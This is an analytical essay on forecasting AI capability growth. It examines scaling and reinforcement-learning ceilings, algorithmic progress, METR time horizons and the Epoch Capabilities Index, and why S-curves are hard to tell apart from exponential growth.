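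The straight line in ability also depends on the choice of a logistic curve, which determines how far apart scores of 90% and 99% are in ability. A different S-shaped curve would space the models differently. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of time horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale. Two analysts may therefore describe the same progress as "exponential" and "linear" only because they use different scales.

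### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Labs can also use compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to train R1-Zero this way, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far this kind of spending can go. They fitted each training recipe with a curve that has an explicit ceiling:

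R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its value before training, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain is reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time, so if a lab increased the compute for one recipe exponentially over the years, the success rate would follow an S-curve over time.

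The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly spent training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues kept back 1,000 problems and regularly tested the model on them, with 16 attempts at each. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. This is a holdout test, but it covers only a doubling of compute, and a curve that has begun to flatten is easier to extend than one still rising steeply.

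The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Using larger batches of problems and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that did better at small scale had lower ceilings, so a short trial could easily favor a recipe that would do worse at large scale.

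Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, whose ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of the established recipes they compared it with. Removing any single improvement hardly changed the ceiling. The gains evidently overlap, so adding up the benefits of separate improvements would overstate what a new recipe can achieve.

Better recipes can therefore raise the ceiling, but more compute alone soon brings a given recipe close to its ceiling. With B at about 2, as in these experiments, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about nine times as much compute, which is less than the increase from o1 to o3. Further progress then depends on better recipes, stronger starting models or new problems to learn from. Each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, so the study doesn't establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning as a whole.

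Adopting large-scale reinforcement learning may also have given each lab a one-time speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reinforcement learning caused both changes, they are only weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

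### Longer thinking

Labs can also use compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each answer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose with the logarithm of this compute as well. Longer thinking makes every answer cost more, so the limit depends on how much a better answer is worth. A customer may pay 100 times more for a mathematical proof but not for a restaurant recommendation.

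Pretraining loss doesn't reflect either of these newer uses of compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection to using loss to set limits on AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, at 137 compared with 149.

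In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, but the models became far more capable. Measured by loss alone, progress would have appeared to plateau.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in the loss. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly rise among the best open-weight models. Ivanov acknowledges that closed models may differ, particularly if their developers have spent more on reinforcement learning.

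### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually express this progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. Multiplying that factor by the annual growth in actual compute gives the annual growth in "effective compute".

Ho and colleagues estimated the factor from their ability scores. At fixed compute, the ability of leading models rose by about 0.3 units a year, and dividing this by the effect of compute on ability gives a factor of about six. The estimate ranges from one, which would mean no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the effect of compute. Estimating that effect from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of four, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20.

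Most other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a factor of 3.22 a year for reaching a fixed test score, and a halving of the required pretraining compute every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. Tadepalli also notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, a factor of 2.7 makes effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. The million-fold increase that halves the loss under the 2020 formula would then take 5.3 years instead of 8.6.

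That calculation treats algorithms and compute as independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chip improvements under Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain over the same period. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer design behind today's language models accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla rule accounts for most of the rest.

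These findings weaken one part of Ord's argument, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of quality by a constant factor and leave the diminishing returns as steep as before. A gain that grows with scale makes the diminishing returns less steep. But the findings also make it less likely that better algorithms could make up for a slowdown in compute. If the largest gains appear only at larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Much of the historical rate of that progress also came from two changes that developers can't make again.

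Algorithmic progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Tadepalli models this, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. Better algorithms get more research work out of the same chips, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of AI research labor and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

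Tadepalli's best estimate is that each doubling of effort yields 1.07 doublings of AI labor, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That is barely above the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs in 49% of the simulations. The rate of algorithmic progress is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent the acceleration even if AI labor were plentiful.

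## Measured capability trends and the ceilings of the tests

METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known picture of AI progress, and the New York Times has compared it to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that Moore's law describes something people can count, whereas each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks METR has available. By spring 2026, the leading models could do most of the longest of those tasks.

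### From human task times to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI capability in a unit people understand. METR first times people on self-contained tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and a program checks whether they succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version it introduced in January 2026, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those.

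An AI agent then tries each task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so the fitted h is the model's 50% time horizon. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is

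h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is usually much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

The last step is a regression. METR takes the models that set a new record on release and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. The method estimates h without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a straight line.

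A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's chance of success is about even across such tasks overall, but it varies widely from one task to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed a third every time and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from testers whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project.

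### Doubling times up to January 2026

The original chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. The new set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, though METR had timed people on only five of those.

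| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row barely changed because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

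The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about 2.2 times as fast as over the whole period from 2019, but that estimate uses few data points and METR gives no interval for it. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. A doubling time of four months is close to the revised estimate since 2023, though some later news reports, including Newsroom America's, describe it as the original finding.

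### When the tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and the top of its 95% interval was 2.3 times as high. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, so the top was more than five times the estimate of 12 hours. In May 2026, METR marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable and added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its estimated horizon was at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and only five tasks in the suite were that long.

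Comparing two models with the formula above shows why five tasks are too few. Both have a β of 0.6, and one has twice the horizon of the other.

| Task length | Chance of success with a 12-hour horizon | Chance of success with a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% |

On five 16-hour tasks, the weaker model would solve 2.3 on average and the stronger one 2.8. Luck on a single task could therefore hide a doubling of the horizon, or make the horizon appear to have doubled when it had not.

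Because there are so few long tasks, better results on short ones can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Perfect scores on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

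Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate a lot. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private cut it by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of that drop came from excluding five published machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Replacing the logistic curve with other shapes lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, and correcting a mistake in METR's fitting had already lowered them by up to 20%.

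If a capability had levelled off, successive models would keep failing the same tasks, and many tasks in the suite would remain unsolved. The models' horizons would cluster without their intervals widening, and a harder test would show the same clustering. If the test has instead become too easy, the models fail too few tasks to show how far their abilities extend. The upper end of the interval then rises sharply, the estimate depends heavily on how the data are analysed, and longer tasks can separate the models again.

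In spring 2026, METR's data showed all the signs of a test reaching its ceiling, except that nobody yet knew how models would perform on longer tasks. The points on its chart became unreliable, but the chart never flattened the way a percentage score would have. METR then added no points to the public chart between May and November, although it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it had yet to measure.

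### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended the series on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest tasks in the previous suite took about 30 hours, less than a 40-hour work week. The longer tasks revealed further growth, so the limit seen in spring was caused by the test.

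The new figure also provides a rough check on the earlier doubling times. Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would grow in a year to 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 93 hours at the rate since 2024. The new figure, a work week, is closest to 37 hours. The match could partly be luck, because the two suites contain different tasks and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to 12 hours.

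Longer tasks are harder to time, however. Faisal notes that human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and timing several experts for a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive. In the earlier suite, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three.

### Errors in the human times

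METR's standard calculation treats each task length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

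The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's horizons are too high by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time is 3.6 months, models will reach any given level a little over four months later than the chart implies. That delay is small for a forecast that covers several years, but a 2.3-fold error in task length is large for anyone deciding whether today's model can do a particular job.

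The known errors bias the horizons in both directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler. But when estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, which makes the best models look too capable. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating from the resulting horizons back to zero noise. This reduced the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

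An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

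METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty separately, based on which models solved it, and then fitted a flexible curve called a spline relating difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take.

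Tasks got steadily harder for AI as they got longer over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline on data it had not been fitted to by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each from the other four. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

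Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports it. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

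A larger problem is that nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take several weeks. If difficulty again barely rises with length in that range, a small gain in ability would make the measured horizon jump. If difficulty rises steeply, the measured horizon could stall even while ability kept improving steadily. That would give a plateau on METR's chart a third possible explanation, besides weak models and missing tasks.

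### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index with the same kind of logistic formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 tests. The formula estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty at once, without using human completion times. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The index is also less likely to reach a ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on the old ones.

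The scale's units, however, mean little by themselves, because Epoch AI defined them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had set GPT-5 at 230 instead, the same rise since the first reasoning models would be 70 points a year rather than 14.

The index also rises in a straight line partly because of how the formula defines ability. It can be rewritten in terms of the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

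p / (1 − p) = exp(s(a − d))

where a is ability, d is difficulty and s is the slope. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds on a given test by the same factor. Suppose that 14 points multiply the odds on some test by four. A model that starts at 20% would then score 50% after one year, 80% after two and 94% after three. The index records this as steady linear progress, the odds grow exponentially, and the test score has nearly levelled off.

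METR's formula has the same form, with ln h in place of ability and ln t in place of difficulty. The index is therefore comparable to the logarithm of a time horizon, and linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. The formula does not guarantee steady growth over time, so the straight line is an empirical result.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or has made "a big leap" depend on such a unit.

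This criticism is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because stretching the top of the scale can turn a straight line into one that curves upward. It is weaker against a claim that progress has stopped, because new models that are no better than old ones get the same score on every scale. A sudden change of pace also still shows up after any smooth rescaling, although its size may change.

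### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up and found something close to a sudden change. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to early data and scored them on how well they predicted the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated this.

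Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how fast progress has become.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the WeirdML result is a reason not to assume the speedup is general, since the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics.

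None of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared has a ceiling. They were a straight line, the pair of lines, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that could accelerate but not slow down. The line with a bend could have turned downwards, and the line for reasoning models could have been less steep than the other line in the pair. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up between 2023 and early 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether a ceiling lies ahead. Adding a logistic curve would probably not have changed the result on the three accelerating measures, because data that are still speeding up contain almost no information about where a ceiling might be.

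### Judgment and real work

The measures that sped up also all use tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks because the model gets a clear signal of success. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

METR's November update tested two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

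Judgment has therefore not levelled off either, but no one can yet say how fast it is improving. Grades like these rank the models but can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Models also do worse on real work than on tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

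The gap looks very large in data from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons on tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

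Part of this gap is expected. Employees' tasks depend on context that METR deliberately removes from its own tasks, and people may judge the results more strictly than a program would. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but at very different levels.

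If the horizon on real work were a constant fraction of the horizon on METR's tasks, both would double at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. A widening gap would be a more serious problem for METR's trend than a constant one, but four months of data from one company can't establish a separate growth rate.

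## Telling an S-curve from an exponential before it bends

A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits past exponential growth as well as an exponential does. Past data therefore can't rule out a ceiling, and they seldom show where it is until growth has visibly slowed. In early 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons that put the inflection point in June 2025. Less than a month later, METR measured a new model at more than three times their curve's ceiling.

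### What the early part of the curve reveals

A logistic curve's relative growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where r is the early rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. When y is 5% of K, this rate is only 5% below r. The curve itself is also only 5% below the exponential it started on, because its ratio to that exponential is also 1 − y/K.

Solving the logistic formula for time gives the wait until the inflection point:

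t0 − t = ln(K/y − 1) / r

At 5% of the ceiling, K/y is 20 and the inflection point is ln(19)/r, or 2.94/r, away. One doubling at the early rate takes 0.693/r, so this is about 4.2 doublings, or 17 months for a quantity that doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Slowdown in growth so far | Doublings until inflection | Months until inflection, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
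| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 27 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 13 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Measurement error can easily hide the slowdown in the first few rows. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 leaves the growth rate uncertain by about 20% in either direction. A slowdown would not exceed 20% until the horizon had reached a fifth of its ceiling, eight months before the inflection point. Noticing it would take even longer, because an estimate based on several years of data mostly reflects growth in the earlier years.

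Single measurements help even less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A logistic curve stays within a factor of two of the exponential it initially follows until it reaches its inflection point.

The height of the ceiling is harder still to estimate. Raising it tenfold delays the inflection point by ln(10)/r, which is only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months in this example. A forecaster who is wrong about the inflection point by 13 months is therefore wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same early rate, one towards a ceiling of 100 and the other towards 1,000. When the first reaches 5.0, the second is at 5.2, and METR's error bars are too wide to tell the two apart.

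Mistaking an S-curve for an exponential also leads to large errors. An exponential extended from the moment the first quantity reaches 5 will be about 5% too high at the start and more than four times too high two years later.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

Debecker and Modis measured these errors in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) by fitting some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors in the data and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

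Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. Half of the curve means everything up to the inflection point, so the rule doesn't support predictions of that point made in advance. METR's horizon estimates also have errors far larger than 10%. And the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the rule describes how well a fit recovers a ceiling that exists, but can't show that a real trend has one.

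Modis (2007) adds in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. Modis usually runs several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the expected error but consistent with a bias toward low ceilings.

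Past data can also change. When Modis returned to a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, some of its time-horizon estimates changed by more than half, enough to create or remove a bend at the end of a short series.

Modis also thinks forecasters need a reason to expect an S-curve, ideally something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. A new product has a limited number of buyers, and a virus has limited people to infect. No one has identified a comparable resource that AI models use up as they complete longer tasks. Money and chips are limited, but running short of them would slow the growth of compute without setting a maximum task length.

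### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics ought to be easier to forecast, since researchers know the mechanism and receive new data every day. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested this on the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model with an added group for people in lockdown, who can't be infected until they leave it. They estimated the whole range of parameter values compatible with the data, rather than picking the single best fit.

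With data up to March 29, 2020, the 95% interval ranged from active cases levelling off to continued exponential growth at a slower rate. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around April 18, three weeks later.

The 26% wasn't necessarily a bad forecast, because Spain tightened its lockdown on March 30, which changed the conditions the forecast assumed. Any forecast of this kind has this problem, because people respond to a worrying curve in ways that change it.

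Cases had begun to bend below the exponential by late March, but this was not a reliable sign of a peak. In the model, a lockdown that is too weak produces the same bend, followed by a second, slower exponential. The median parameter values from the Spanish data imply that cases first doubled every 1.7 days and would eventually have doubled every 31 days, so growth would have slowed greatly without stopping. A logistic curve can't represent this outcome because it always levels off, so fitting one to a bending trend assumes from the start that growth will stop.

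Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic with no measurement error, fitted the model to its growth phase and still got a wide range of predictions. Only 3% of these wrongly showed the epidemic under control, so the model was mostly right on the most important question, but how fast and how far the epidemic would grow remained uncertain.

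Estimates of the final total usually settle only after the turning point. In the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, new cases peaked on May 24. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports an estimated final total of 223 cases using data up to May 25, 271 using data up to May 29, and 249 using data up to June 6. The peak became detectable a week after it had passed. The second wave came after the first had appeared to level off.

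Some forecasts have been right. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes one that correctly put the turning point at April 13, 2022, but it was finished only three days earlier. Outside knowledge can help forecasters predict a turning point further ahead. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, notes that mosquitoes become scarce there from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing a plausible date in advance made the estimates of the final size converge as more data came in.

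### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to find a turning point in AI capability is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is a model's 50% time horizon, d its release date and γ the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on June 6, 2025. METR had ruled out a plateau in the near future partly because its own logistic fit put the inflection point far ahead.

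METR originally estimated 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the record models before and after that date. The curve was then at half its ceiling, so the ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes.

The data they used did show a slowdown. The record horizon rose from 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 94 minutes with o3 in April, a doubling time of about ten weeks. It then rose to only 173 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of about eight months.

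But this depended on where the series stopped. Ge and colleagues' list of models doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR published the model's horizon, 289 minutes on the original tasks, on December 19, well before the preprint. Adding this one model cuts the doubling time since o3 from eight months to about four and a half.

The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone didn't rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also wide, from 81 to 411 minutes, so the slowdown was no better established than the recovery.

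### Base models and reasoning as separate S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a separate logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning kept the total rising as those gains ran out.

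Fitted to METR's data, the base curve had its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The reasoning curve had its inflection point on June 6, 2026, four months after the preprint. The same researchers fitted both curves to the same 15 models, but the inflection points were more than 18 months apart. The second was also more than six months beyond the last data point, where the data constrained the fit least.

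They support the idea with a theorem about k logistic curves multiplied together, with inflection points spaced evenly at intervals of α (at least 2):

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and x is time. Before the first inflection point, f grows roughly as exp(kx). After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. In between, it is approximately

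f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of that expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. It falls because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and each part stops contributing once it saturates. With three components, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then towards zero, so an initial doubling time of four months lengthens to six months, then to a year, before growth stops.

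A fixed set of components therefore produces growth that keeps slowing, so its curve on a logarithmic chart bends downwards throughout. METR's data had bent upwards, because the doubling time had shortened even on the original tasks.

The fitted equation can produce an acceleration because a technology that doesn't exist yet multiplies the total by one, and so has no effect until it arrives. In the theorem, by contrast, every component grows exponentially from the beginning, including technologies that nobody has invented. If each new technology eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, and one arrives every year, the horizon will grow about tenfold a year for as long as they keep arriving. Modis describes similar cascades among products and technologies, with a new S-curve starting as the old one flattens.

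Steady exponential growth then requires a steady supply of breakthroughs, and Ge and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees one. But their model doesn't show that reasoning will be the last breakthrough. The theorem proves that growth ends when the components run out, but the number of components is an assumption, and the date of the plateau comes entirely from the fit.

### How the curves compared

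Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 |
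| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The choice of error measure explains much of this seemingly decisive ranking. A 20% miss is 48 minutes on a four-hour horizon and 0.8 minutes on a four-minute horizon. After squaring, the first counts 3,600 times as much, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the last few models. Predicting a horizon of zero for the original GPT-4, which METR had put at 5.4 minutes, would add less than two points to the mean squared error, but the error on a logarithmic scale would be infinite.

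METR fitted its line to logarithms, so that a 20% miss counts the same at any length. Castro and colleagues also fitted their epidemic data on a logarithmic scale, explaining that a linear scale would give too much weight to later dates. The single S-curve is the only one of the five that was chosen to minimize the error in the table, which gives it a large advantage.

The last row of the table shows how misleading the comparison is. The version with two exponentials becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it should fit at least as well. Its error is instead more than eight times as large, so the figures partly measure how each curve was fitted rather than whether its shape is right.

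All five errors are also in-sample: each curve was scored on the same data used to fit it. Extra parameters reduce this kind of error whether or not they improve forecasts. METR's line has two parameters, the single S-curve has three, and the versions with base and reasoning have six or more. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 without refitting would raise the single S-curve's error from 27 to more than 500.

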